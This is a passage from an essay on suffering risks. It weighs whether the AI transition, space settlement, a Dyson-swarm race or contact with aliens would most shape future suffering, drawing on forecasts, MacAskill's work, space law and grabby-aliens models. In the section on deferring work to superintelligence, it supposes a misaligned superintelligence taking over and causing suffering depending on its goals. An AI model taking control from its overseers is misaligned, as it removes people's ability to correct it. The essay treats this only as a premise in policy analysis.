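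MacAskill's figure could also understate how much this century will settle about suffering. If a sadistic dictatorship is the main source of extreme suffering, and this century determines whether one arises, then most of the uncertainty about suffering might disappear while much of the uncertainty about flourishing remained. The figure is the best available estimate of how much this century will settle overall, but we shouldn't assume it holds for s-risks.

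Even human extinction might not settle how much suffering there will be. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization if most other mammals survived. He gives aliens around a 50% chance of settling our part of the universe if no intelligent life re-evolved on Earth. If both chances were 50%, there would be a 25% chance that our region stayed empty. Otherwise, another species or aliens would still make decisions that could cause vast suffering, though no human could influence them.

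### Who decides, and what they decide

A lock-in can fix who makes the decisions without fixing how much suffering results. If one government gained permanent control of Earth in 2040, its constitution might require digital copies of criminals to suffer for a million years, or it might forbid anyone to create a mind that suffers. In either case, the transition would have directly settled part of the outcome for s-risks. But the constitution might only specify how each ruler appoints the next. Who ruled would then be predictable for a very long time, while the amount of suffering would depend on what the rulers chose to do when they first reached other planets, ran enormous simulations or met a rival.

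Immortality and concentrated power mainly settle who makes decisions. MacAskill notes that a dictator might later give up power or think at length about moral questions, though he doubts that people who face no opposition would reflect well. Designed successors and self-modification come closer to settling the outcome because they can make values permanent. Even then, the outcome can depend on later events. A ruler who is permanently indifferent to the suffering of simulated minds will allow it if allowing it becomes useful, which may depend on technology that nobody has invented yet or on a rival's threats.

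So later moments can still be pivotal after a lock-in of power, but they may not offer any leverage to people outside the ruling group. A fund with a few billion dollars could do little against a government that owns the Solar System, and nothing against rulers who have made their beliefs unchangeable. Rulers who merely don't care about suffering might still accept advice on reducing it, particularly if doing so requires little of them. A respected institution or a record of sound research would then be more useful than money, but people would probably have to earn that respect before power became so concentrated.

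### When the later moments arrive early

The distinction between the AI transition and what follows it also depends on time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the last century into a decade to illustrate the tenfold speed-up they expect from AI. On that timetable, the Manhattan Project starts three months before the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

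Human thought and political institutions wouldn't speed up to match technological change. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest imagining that a century of technological change took its usual hundred years, but everybody was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers would help, but people would still have to understand the advice and agree to act on it.

Physical industry could also grow quickly. Today, factories stop growing when they run out of workers. If robots can do the work, they can build more robots and factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse think output could then double every few years or even every few months. They calculate that the minimum energy needed to accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun emits in a minute. The probes could reach the ten nearest star systems in about a decade.

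A rough calculation suggests that the settlement of other stars could begin within the lifetimes of people who saw the first AGI. Collectors that captured a millionth of the Sun's output would gather as much energy in about two years as the Sun emits in a minute. They would supply about 20 million times as much power as humanity uses now, which is about 24 doublings. Building them would take 60 years if power doubled every two and a half years, or 12 years if it doubled every six months. Real engines would waste a lot of energy, but collecting ten times as much power would take only three or four more doublings.

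The same governments, companies and AI systems could then be in charge during both the AI transition and space settlement. Early decisions about AI would carry over to space almost automatically. If a company dominated the economy in 2040, and nobody had time to replace it, it would decide what kind of minds to put on the probes in 2055. Donors would also have less need to keep savings safe for centuries, since a donor alive today might live to spend them.

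But events that come close together can still have separate outcomes. If a treaty on AI weapons left out wild animals on other planets, a space treaty signed 15 years later could still cover them. Governments might also agree to delay some events. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an international ban, at least for a time, on sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System, so that people could use superintelligence to think about how to govern space before anyone settles it. And some events depend on journeys that no technology could make short. Even at 99% of the speed of light, reaching most of the accessible galaxies would take up to 30 billion years. Faster research might bring forward the first launch, but it could do little to hasten a meeting with aliens a billion light years away.

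### What can wait for superintelligence?

If AI will soon be much better than humans at solving problems, perhaps we should leave most of the work on s-risks to AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a general version of this proposal. Its supporters argue that a misaligned superintelligence will take over and make every other challenge irrelevant, while an aligned one will be able to solve the other challenges for us. They conclude that only alignment is worth working on now.

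The first half of this argument fails for s-risks. A misaligned superintelligence could still cause enormous suffering or very little, depending on its goals and on how it treats rivals. Even someone sure that humans will lose control has reason to care which kind of system takes over.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some work can wait. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, for example, a donor who pays people to search for drugs by hand today will only make a difference until that happens. Much research on s-risks may be able to wait for the same reason. Superintelligence could probably work out which physical processes give rise to suffering, or draft a detailed system of property rights for other stars, far better than we can.

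Other work can't wait, because the problem arises before AI can help with it. For example, a group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country. They would then control the superintelligence that came later, so nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power. In other cases, the opportunity to act comes well before the problem. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to reach major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant agreement has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. New institutions take years to negotiate. Politicians and chief executives also serve for years at a time, so most of those in office when superintelligence arrives will have started before anyone knew the date.

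The best opportunity to share power may come while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise to share the benefits if it wins. Most governments would value a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources much more than a 20% chance of all of them. If value rises with the square root of resources, for example, the guarantee is worth about 45% as much as total control, and the gamble only 20%. But once one side has won, it has no selfish reason to agree to share. An actor that values resources in proportion to their amount would be indifferent between the guarantee and the gamble even before the race is decided, and some AI systems might value resources that way.

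The most serious problem with leaving s-risks to superintelligence is that an aligned system pursues the aims of whoever directs it. It can help its owners cure cancer without prompting from altruists if they want to, but if they have no interest in simulated minds, they may never tell it to prevent those minds from suffering, even if it knows exactly how. Research on preventing such suffering can therefore wait more safely than efforts to ensure that someone with power will want to use it. Those efforts include passing early laws on digital minds, limiting any one group's control of AI, and choosing responsible people to run governments and AI companies.

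### How soon could the transition come?

Recent forecasts put the transition anywhere from next year to the second half of the century. The later dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026. It reports a survey of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records of prediction. The milestone was a commercially available AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The typical respondent in each group gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

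The earlier dates come from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a forecast published on 10 November by the AI Futures Project, which models AI progress. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

| Forecast | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 2050 (a quarter chance by 2039, three quarters by 2065), if before 2100 |
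| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human researchers working without AI | Probably during 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The definitions explain only part of the gap. The survey took place in April and May, before the evidence that most influenced the November forecast, and its respondents have tended to be too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054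 for AI to solve an open problem in mathematics on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. AI appears to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important ones.

The November forecast depends heavily on a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

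Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The forecasters had also changed their minds quickly. Less than three months earlier, the AI Futures Project had judged that AI was advancing at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, its own scenario of very rapid progress, and even the member with the shortest timelines gave only a 50% chance of the AI-researcher milestone before 2029.

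Todd's results are a good reason to expect the transition well before 2047, but a forecast that can move this far in three months is a poor reason to plan only for 2027. The date affects how long savers would have to wait for interstellar settlement to start. If AI could replace human workers by 2028, and building enough power for interstellar probes took another 12 to 60 years, the first launches would come between 2040 and 2088. If the transition came in 2050, they would come between 2062 and 2110. Money set aside today would therefore have to last between 14 and 84 years.

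## Could space settlement matter more than the AI transition?

Almost all the resources a civilization from Earth could ever use lie outside the Solar System, so most of the suffering in a large future would probably happen there too. That alone doesn't make settlement pivotal, because the winners of the AI transition may already have decided what to build with those resources. Settlement could matter more than the transition if several powers are still competing when it begins, or if a single ruler hasn't yet decided how to use them.

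### How settlement could multiply suffering

The simplest mechanism is population growth. If a civilization grows a billionfold and, by becoming kinder, cuts the share of its minds that live in agony by a factor of a thousand, it still has a million times as many minds in agony as before. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, would not call this an s-risk. He points out that nearly every life contains some suffering, so on a simple count any large expansion would qualify. He reserves the term for outcomes in which lives on the whole go vastly worse than they would have otherwise. That usage suits people who think enough happiness can make up for agony, but for someone trying to reduce total suffering, the millionfold increase matters however pleasant the other lives are.

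Settlers could also take wild animals with them. If they gave a dead planet air and water, they might stock it with ecosystems like Earth's, where many species produce far more young than can survive. This could go on for a very long time without anyone making another decision about it. It is less likely if the settlers are digital minds, which would have much less use for forests than people with bodies might.

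Gottlieb is more hopeful about farm animals. Raising chickens and pigs in a space colony would be impractical, and he thinks the demand for meat there could speed up the development of meat grown without animals. That seems right for farm animals, but it wouldn't help wild animals or simulated minds.

Distance makes all of these problems harder to correct. Gottlieb cites Kevin Kohler's estimate, based on the Roman, Mongol, British and Russian empires, that a government can govern only places that a message can reach within about three months and an army within about six. Mars is well within these limits, but even the nearest star is far outside them. If a settlement around that star began torturing minds, the news would take more than four years to reach the Solar System, and any force sent in response would take at least as long again to arrive.

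Kohler's empires relied on governors who could change their minds or rebel. An AI system with a fixed constitution would not need messages from home, so the people who launched a settlement might determine its values for a very long time, even though they could no longer correct a mistake. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Space governance* describes how self-replicating probes launched in one short burst could settle most of the places that anyone will ever settle. If so, the launch would be the last good opportunity to prevent a great deal of suffering.

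### The case against expansion

Some writers think these dangers make settlement a terrible idea. The philosopher Torres argued in 2018 that it would produce astronomical amounts of suffering. As scattered populations changed in body, culture and ideology, they would become alien to one another and find new reasons to fight, and no government could keep the peace across such distances.

In 2020, the political scientist Daniel Deudney made a broader case against space expansion, mainly within the Solar System, that considers catastrophes of every kind. Gottlieb sorts it into six dangers. Settlement would create new opportunities for violent war. It would turn natural threats into weapons, since anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. It would weaken existing restraints on dangerous technology, make totalitarian rule more likely, and split humanity into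 groups with little in common. It would also bring hazards nobody has thought of yet.

Gottlieb asks whether each danger would be smaller if everyone stayed on Earth. Some of Deudney's points look weak on that test. Bases around the Solar System could intercept natural asteroids sooner, so the total risk of an impact might fall even if the risk of a deliberate one rose. Superintelligence would probably arrive before or alongside large settlements, so settlement could hardly be what removed the restraints on it. People may also greatly alter their bodies and minds without leaving Earth. But Gottlieb concedes that war between populations that have diverged may be a real problem, which is also the centre of Torres's argument.

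If forced to choose, Gottlieb would favor settling space, though without much confidence. He weighs future happiness against future suffering, so his answer could be correct even if settlement greatly increased s-risks. He discusses an imagined future in which an attempt to make Venus habitable has failed, leaving two billion people there with chronic breathing problems, while half a million people on Mars are even worse off. He replies that most reasonable moral theories would still prefer this to a future without those people, as long as their lives were worth living. That is a respectable position in population ethics, but it doesn't address Torres's claim about the amount of suffering.

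Torres could be right about the danger of space settlement even if the time of settlement isn't pivotal, because by the time the ships were ready it might be too late to prevent either the expansion or the wars. Whether the outcome could still be changed then depends on who controls the Solar System.

### The contest for the Sun

In the three-stage model of competition for the long-term future, published in November 2025, a single actor could take lasting control of civilization at any of three stages. The first is on Earth, where someone might control the most powerful AI or master machines that build copies of themselves. If nobody takes control then, someone might capture most of the Sun's energy. If nobody does that either, someone might reach most of the galaxy's stars before anyone else.

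Capturing the Sun's energy would take a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. A company could start with a few collectors powering a mine on an asteroid. The mine would supply material for more collectors, which would power more mining, and so on. This growth would look unimpressive for most of its course. In Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg's 2013 plan for taking Mercury apart, miners would extract 99% of the material in the last four of 31 years. The swarm would also become useful long before it was complete. Collectors that caught only a thousandth of the Sun's output would already dwarf every power source on Earth, and ten more doublings would complete the swarm.

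In the three-stage model, the collecting area grows about 80-fold in the first four years of the feedback loop. If one company invested $500 million, a rival that noticed four years later would have to invest about $40 billion to catch up. If two rivals grow at the same rate, and neither interferes with the other until together they have captured all the sunlight, the value of a one-year head start depends on how fast they grow.

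| Time for a swarm to double | Leader's advantage from a one-year head start | Leader's final share of the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.15 times | 53% |
| 6 months | 4 times | 80% |
| 1 month | 4,096 times | 99.98% |

A year's lead hardly matters at the slow end but is decisive at the fast end. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that building a collector takes five years, but the model's author thinks advanced robots might need only days or weeks, though a shortage of some rare material could slow them down. The rivals could also interfere with each other without weapons. Collectors closer to the Sun shade those farther out, so each side would want to build nearer than the other until the heat became unmanageable.

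The model's author estimates that construction could start between 2035 and 2060 and would take 20 to 60 years, and admits that the range is a subjective judgement. The author also guesses that the contest on Earth determines about 70% of the long-term future, the contest for the Sun about 30%, and the contest for the galaxy almost nothing. The galaxy's share is so small because anyone who wants the galaxy would do better to capture the Sun first. A swarm can power far more probe launches than any power station on Earth, and its owner could block the lasers that a rival's ship needs to speed up or slow down.

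Readers of the model raised good objections to the 30% figure. One was that industry on Earth can still grow by many orders of magnitude, so a leading power could pull far ahead of everyone else before expanding into space. Another was that any power with self-replicating factories would know how much it would lose by delaying a year, so none would wait that long to start. The author replied that a weaker country might still overtake the leaders by investing unusually heavily in space while they concentrated on Earth.

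The assumption of secrecy is harder to defend. The model's author gives a company only about a 20% chance of passing off a swarm as ordinary asteroid mining, and doesn't expect the deception to last long. One commenter compared today's space mining research to a medieval blacksmith's shop and the machinery the plan requires to a modern battery factory. Closing that gap would take a programme larger than Apollo, which rivals would notice.

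These objections suggest that the Sun deserves less than 30%, since most of what would give someone a decisive lead in space would already have given them one on Earth. The model's author has since said that it might not matter very much. But the low figure for the galaxy also needs a second look, because the split concerns when a single actor could take control. MacAskill estimates that this century will resolve about a third of our uncertainty about the future's value, which leaves far more open than the split does, partly because knowing who is in charge doesn't tell us everything they will do. The model's author is also about 90% confident that an unregulated scramble for the galaxy would be a moral catastrophe, partly because of s-risks. If several powers survive the contest for the Sun, no one may ever control the galaxy, but how they divide it and what they allow in it could determine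 most of the suffering that ever occurs.

### Why the first allocation could last

An early division of the stars would matter much less if later wars kept changing it. MacAskill's essay for Forethought on lasting effects gives a reason to think they wouldn't. If holding a star system takes far fewer resources than conquering one, whoever receives it first can keep it indefinitely. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until someone invented a way to overcome them, but once technology stops improving, there may be no such inventions left.

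Several features of interstellar war seem to favour the defender. An attacker 100 light years away sees its target as it was a century ago, and has to guess what defences the target will have when the weapons arrive a century or more from now. The attacker then waits another hundred years to learn whether the strike worked, by which time the survivors may have rebuilt. Defenders can use the full power of their star locally. A cloud of debris around the system would absorb the first shots and give warning of the rest.

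The three-stage model includes a guess that a settled star could hold off an equally powerful attacker by using a fifth of its energy, and perhaps as little as a twentieth. Even with a five-to-one defensive advantage, a single star could be overwhelmed by an alliance of six stars of the same size, so a small holding would be safe only if its neighbours were also small or didn't get along. The first ship to reach a star might have almost no defences and a lead of only a few years, while building even a basic swarm could take 20 years. The lasting division of stars may therefore be the one in place after this first round of fighting.

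Different ways of dividing the stars would favour different groups. If each star goes to whoever reaches it first, those with the most power at the start of settlement will own nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. A carefully designed formula might be fairer, but a mistake in it would also last. Owners could later trade stars or give them away, but who ended up with them would still depend heavily on who owned them first.

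Secure borders make wars and the atrocities that accompany them less common, but they also protect a ruler who tortures minds at home, because even a coalition of neighbours who wanted to stop the torture would lose too much by intervening. An agreement on what owners may do with their stars would therefore be most valuable if it were reached before anyone has a star to defend.

### A billion settlements

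Independent settlements also seem dangerous simply because there could be so many of them. If each has some chance of doing something unspeakable, such as filling a Dyson swarm with tortured digital minds, then with enough settlements at least one of them surely will. Suppose there are N settlements and each independently commits such an atrocity with probability p. The chance of at least one is

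1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at one in a million and N at a billion, this is about 1 − 5 × 10^−435. Since a single star might support 10^25 minds, one such atrocity would be an s-risk by itself. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that independence leads to more suffering. The relevant comparison is a galaxy in which every settlement follows the same rule, with a one-in-a-million chance that the rule requires the atrocity.

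| | Independent settlements | One common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one atrocity | Almost 100% | 0.0001% |
| Expected number of atrocities | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Number if there are any at all | About 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

The expected number is N × p in both cases. Independence replaces a small chance of horror everywhere with nearly certain horror in a few places. People who think even one hell is too many, whatever else exists, will prefer the common rule, but someone who wants to minimize expected suffering has no reason to prefer either.

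A central authority might still reduce expected suffering if it could prevent atrocities. Suppose it prevents 90% of those that settlements would otherwise commit, which reduces the expected number from 1,000 to 100. If it also has a one-in-a-million chance of imposing the atrocity on every settlement, that adds 1,000, and the total of 1,100 is slightly worse than having no authority. If the chance is one in ten million, the total is only 200. In general, an authority that prevents a share s of atrocities reduces expected suffering only if its own chance of imposing the atrocity everywhere is below roughly s × p. It therefore has to be about as trustworthy as a typical settlement, which is a demanding standard if it began by seizing power.

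The formula also overstates how certain an atrocity would be, because real settlements wouldn't be independent. If one company launched all the probes, the settlements would start with the same designers' values and mistakes, and our uncertainty would mostly be about those designers. Diversity would protect against that shared error but lead to more local ones. A few firm prohibitions, with everything else left to each settlement, would combine some of the advantages of uniformity and diversity, because a short rule against torture is much less likely to be used for torture than a government with general powers.

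### Who expands fastest?

These calculations treat p as fixed, but expansion itself might raise it. Two groups competing for the same stars might both want to fill the universe with happy minds, while only one cares about causing suffering along the way. Before launching, that group has to consider whether its mining software can feel pain, whether someone cruel could seize its probes, and whether expansion could start a war. The other group can launch at once. If the first to arrive keeps each star, the careful group will end up with fewer stars, and the largest civilizations will tend to care little about suffering.

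The careful group could try to launch first and leave some questions for later, such as what a good life for a digital mind involves, which it could decide in a million years' time. But it would need to know before launch whether the minds running its probes would suffer, because any suffering would happen during the journey. It would also have to prepare for conflict before meeting a rival. Alternatively, its members could join the less scrupulous group and argue for caution from the inside, though they might lose influence if they slowed the project down.

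The strength of this effect is very uncertain. Building a starship takes a good deal of cooperation and openness to criticism, and those habits might also make a society more humane. The record on Earth is mixed, since the industrial societies that abolished slavery also built factory farms. Rulers who don't care about suffering also can't be blackmailed with threats to cause it, so one kind of s-risk might become rarer as others became more common.

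The strength of the selection also depends on how the law assigns stars. If two fleets travel at the same speed and the first to reach a star keeps it, a group that leaves a year late arrives everywhere second and gets almost nothing. If the powers have divided the stars in advance, the late group keeps its share and loses only one year out of billions. An agreed division would therefore remove most of the penalty for stopping to think about suffering.

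This argument counts against saving resources until settlement is well under way. By then the powerful would be the descendants of those who hurried, and people who wanted to prevent suffering would have few allies. They also couldn't count on winning small concessions from leaders who were merely indifferent, because even a short delay could put a leader behind in the race. The argument is much weaker against saving until just before the first launches. It may even favour waiting until then, if a little money could help to turn a race into an orderly division.

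### What can be governed, and when?

The main international law on space is still the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It bans nuclear weapons in orbit, limits the Moon and other celestial bodies to peaceful uses, and forbids countries to claim sovereignty over them. It is less clear about whether a company may keep what it mines from an asteroid. The Moon Agreement of 1979 set stricter rules on natural resources, but the largest space powers never joined.

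A 2015 US law gives American businesses the right to extract resources in space, according to the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington. Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have passed similar laws. Dozens of countries have signed the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles led by the United States that treat extraction as compatible with the treaty. China and Russia are planning a lunar programme with its own rules.

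American policy has moved towards faster development. An executive order of December 2025 aimed to "unleash commercial development" in space, according to The Blaze's *Trump’s space order shows why the Outer Space Treaty must go*, an opinion column that argued for going further and abandoning the treaty. A UN working group on space resources is moving slowly. *Global Space Futures 2050* (2023) judged a new agreement between states unlikely because relations with China and Russia had deteriorated, but did not rule one out, since states had reached several during the Cold War. In late 2026 there was still no agreed system for allocating asteroids or sunlight, let alone other stars, and no rule that clearly prevented a company from building a Dyson swarm.

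In practice, whoever reaches a place in space first is likely to keep what they find there. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, expects early arrivals at places such as the Moon's south pole, which probably has water ice, to gain influence over later access. Competition for sites on the Moon could set a precedent for how other star systems are settled.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) contains the most specific proposals for avoiding this. MacAskill suggests restrictions that would take effect only when needed, for example once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's or AI had begun to improve itself very rapidly. Governments could limit how much anyone takes, or require several countries to approve large claims. A new space law on some ordinary subject could include a clause requiring international agreement for travel beyond the Solar System,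 except for verified scientific missions. He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance now because hardly anyone in power expects it to matter.

He also recommends that major agreements expire after a set period, perhaps 20 years, unless their members renew them. Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite network, is a precedent. Its founders started with interim agreements in 1964, and because these were temporary, other countries were more willing to join a project dominated by the United States. Negotiations on permanent terms began in 1969 and took four years.

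A serious objection to legislating early is that it could fix today's mistakes in place, and temporary rules would reduce that danger. But rules that expire after a set number of years might lapse in the middle of an AI-driven boom, when the strongest party would have the least reason to renew them. MacAskill mentions that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. It might be safer to keep restrictions on settlement in force until the members agree on a replacement.

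Hardly any of this is about suffering. Even if the stars were divided fairly among a hundred owners, each could still do as they liked in their own territory. MacAskill lists questions that a system of property rights would have to answer, and the most important one for s-risks is whether owners may create beings that suffer egregiously. People concerned about suffering may have to raise that question themselves. They could also press for another idea that 80,000 Hours discusses, requiring probes to keep listening for messages from Earth and to respond to them. A settlement launched with a terrible mistake in its instructions could then receive a correction, even if it took decades to arrive.

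An obvious objection is that AI will make such rules irrelevant. A treaty signed in 2028 might mean nothing in 2050 to a superintelligence or to a company that owns most of the Sun's energy. 80,000 Hours considers this a reason to work on AI instead. Early rules also tend to serve those who are already powerful. Phenomenal World (2026) describes how Intelsat secured positions in geostationary orbit, where satellites stay above one point on the equator. Operators could register "paper satellites" that existed only as filings and turn those filings into real usage rights. Early paperwork can thus determine who gets access later, but it worked in this case because powerful governments wanted it to.

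Space law can make much difference only if no single actor wins control of Earth during the AI transition. An old treaty probably wouldn't restrain a winner. If nobody wins, several strong powers will be facing one another, each afraid of losing the race, and they will need some agreement quickly. An existing text that all of them have signed would be a natural place to start. An early rule is therefore more likely to survive in the futures where it would be useful than it is overall, which strengthens the case for early work on space law.

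Timing is another reason to start early. MacAskill expects perhaps only a few years between when decision-makers realize that widespread settlement is coming and when it begins. In a discussion of corporate power in space, the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge (2026) warns that governance often arrives only after a scandal or financial crisis. It recommends that the US government write conditions into its space contracts while companies still depend on public money, and that it keep alternatives to any single launch provider. Both steps would also make it harder for one company to gain a lead that decides the contest for the Sun.

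80,000 Hours counted only 400 to 500 people working on space governance, with perhaps the equivalent of one full-time researcher on its very long-term effects. The 70:30 split implies that the contest for the Sun is only three sevenths as important as the contest on Earth. Even if that is right, leverage would be higher in the contest for the Sun as long as it attracted less than three sevenths of the resources that the contest on Earth does. It now attracts far less than that, but it will attract much more once mining companies and governments see what is at stake. Someone who thinks settlement matters could therefore do best by funding research and legal drafting during the AI transition and keeping some money for the few years in which governments finally negotiate.

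## Could meeting an alien civilization be a later turning point?

A civilization that spreads far enough from Earth may eventually reach galaxies that another civilization already occupies. The two could fight, threaten each other or trade, and one might try to stop suffering inside the other's borders. On current estimates, the meeting is probably hundreds of millions of years away, if it ever happens. It could matter enormously for suffering but be so distant that saving resources for it would achieve almost nothing.

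### Why humanity looks early

The best-known estimate of when we might meet aliens comes from Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They start by asking why humans seem to have appeared so early in the universe's history. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some roughly two thousand times longer. If planets around those stars can support life, most of the universe's habitable time is still to come.

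The "hard steps" theory of evolution makes the puzzle worse. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that life on Earth had to pass through one or more steps that would each normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. Later writers have suggested that the origin of complex cells was one of them. If there are n hard steps, the chance that a planet completes them all within time T is proportional to T^n. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for twice as long is 64 times as likely to complete them. Long-lived planets should then produce most civilizations, and most of those should appear long after ours.

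Earth's history gives a rough estimate of n, the number of hard steps. On the rare planets where every hard step happens in time, the time before the first step, between steps, and after the last step tends to be divided equally. Earth's window for complex life is about 5.4 billion years. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests around 12 steps, but about 1.1 billion years remain, which suggests around four. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle estimate. With six steps, humanity would be among the earliest 11% or so of civilizations, even if no planet stayed habitable for more than 10 billion years.

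Their explanation is that civilizations like ours can arise only before a deadline. Some civilizations become "grabby", which means that they expand fast, visibly change the regions they occupy and prevent civilizations like ours from arising there. Once grabby civilizations have filled the universe, no new civilization like ours can arise, so any that sees an empty sky must have arisen early.

The model has three parameters. The number of hard steps determines how steeply the birth rate of grabby civilizations rises over time. Our own date determines the overall rate, if we assume it is a typical date for a grabby civilization to begin. The third parameter is the speed of expansion, which Hanson and colleagues conclude is probably more than half the speed of light, because we see no aliens in our sky. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, the light from a civilization that grows at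 half the speed of light fills eight times the volume that the civilization occupies, so newcomers would often see it before it reached them. At 90% of the speed of light, the light fills only 1.4 times the volume.

On these assumptions, about one galaxy in a million produces a grabby civilization, and such civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe. Each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If a civilization from Earth also became grabby, it would meet another in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. In a scenario with six hard steps and expansion at half the speed of light, the chance of a meeting within 19 million years is 1%.

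### How much depends on the assumptions

These results depend on how one reasons from the fact of one's own existence. *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Cook, 2022) compares several approaches. They include the self-sampling assumption, which is the random-draw rule behind MacAskill's base-rate argument, and the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers like us they imply.

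| Approach | Will our descendants share the reachable universe with grabby aliens? |
|---|---|
| Self-indication assumption | Almost certainly |
| Self-sampling assumption | Probably not (about 15%) |
| Betting so as to maximize total welfare | Act as if almost certain |
| Betting so as to maximize average welfare | Act as if probably not |

The second row contradicts Hanson and colleagues, who implicitly used the self-sampling assumption themselves. Cook finds that a deadline does too little to make our date typical. Suppose the universe became habitable 5 billion years after the Big Bang and grabby civilizations fill it at 20 billion. The longest-lived planets would still have 15 billion years, about three times as long as Earth, so with six hard steps their chance of producing advanced life would be 3^6, or 729, times Earth's. A simpler explanation for our date, which requires no aliens,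 is that planets around long-lived stars are uninhabitable. If astronomers learned that such planets could support advanced life, the self-sampling assumption would favour aliens too. After Hanson replied, Cook conceded neglecting independent evidence about the number of hard steps, but still judged the deadline effect too weak.

The last two rows cover what someone should bet on if they expect everyone in exactly the same position to make the same choice. A person who wants to reduce total suffering is closer to the third row than the fourth, because a civilization with more resources can also cause more suffering. But Cook's simple model of war between civilizations doesn't apply to that person. In the model, war wastes resources, so someone who wants to maximize welfare has less to gain in a crowded universe and should bet on it less. Someone trying to prevent suffering would want to prevent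 a destructive war, so the possibility of one could be a reason to bet on the crowded universe more.

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that there may have been no hard steps. In their view, Earth's surface was at first unfit for complex cells, animals or humans, and each appeared after geological change had made the planet suitable. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter's theory, but if they are right, Hanson and colleagues lose their reason for thinking that long-lived planets have such a huge advantage. Intelligent life might also be more common than Carter believed, so the criticism weakens the model without making an encounter less likely.

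Kipping's (2026) model in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* uses only the rate at which galaxies launch self-spreading machines, the machines' speed and the earliest date they could appear, with no hard steps. If the machines travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could first appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, they would have filled half the universe by now even if only one galaxy in a million had ever launched any. If they travel near the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough.

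Nobody knows the real launch rate, and estimates again depend on anthropic assumptions. If λ is the launch rate and k is a constant that combines the speed and the time available, the share of the universe already filled is 1 − e^(−kλ). If civilizations like ours arise in proportion to λ, and only in the unfilled part, their number is proportional to λe^(−kλ), which is largest when kλ = 1. The self-indication assumption therefore favours a universe that is about 63% full. The self-sampling assumption gives almost no guidance, because even a nearly full universe would have some gaps, and we could only be in one of them.

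Aliens might also be harder to see than Hanson and colleagues assume. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) disputes the idea that expanding civilizations must be conspicuous. A search for galaxies where most starlight is turned into waste heat found no obvious cases, but this is evidence against only the most conspicuous civilizations. If we could have missed the others, the fact that we see no aliens no longer shows that they expand fast. According to *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024), the grabby aliens hypothesis fits poorly with the principle that the universe is much the same everywhere, but searches of distant galaxies could in principle confirm it.

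No particular probability that we will ever meet an alien civilization is reliable, but we can be much more confident that any meeting is far away. Cook finds a negligible chance of even observing a grabby civilization within the next 1,000 years, including under the self-indication assumption, which puts aliens closest to us.

### War, threats, trade and rescue

Hanson and colleagues leave open what happens when two grabby civilizations meet. They might fight over territory or keep a peaceful border. If settled stars are as easy to defend as they are in the three-stage model, conquest would be slow and take a lot of resources, and most of each side's galaxies would be far from the fighting. A border war might then cause only a small part of the suffering in either civilization, though even that much suffering could be an s-risk.

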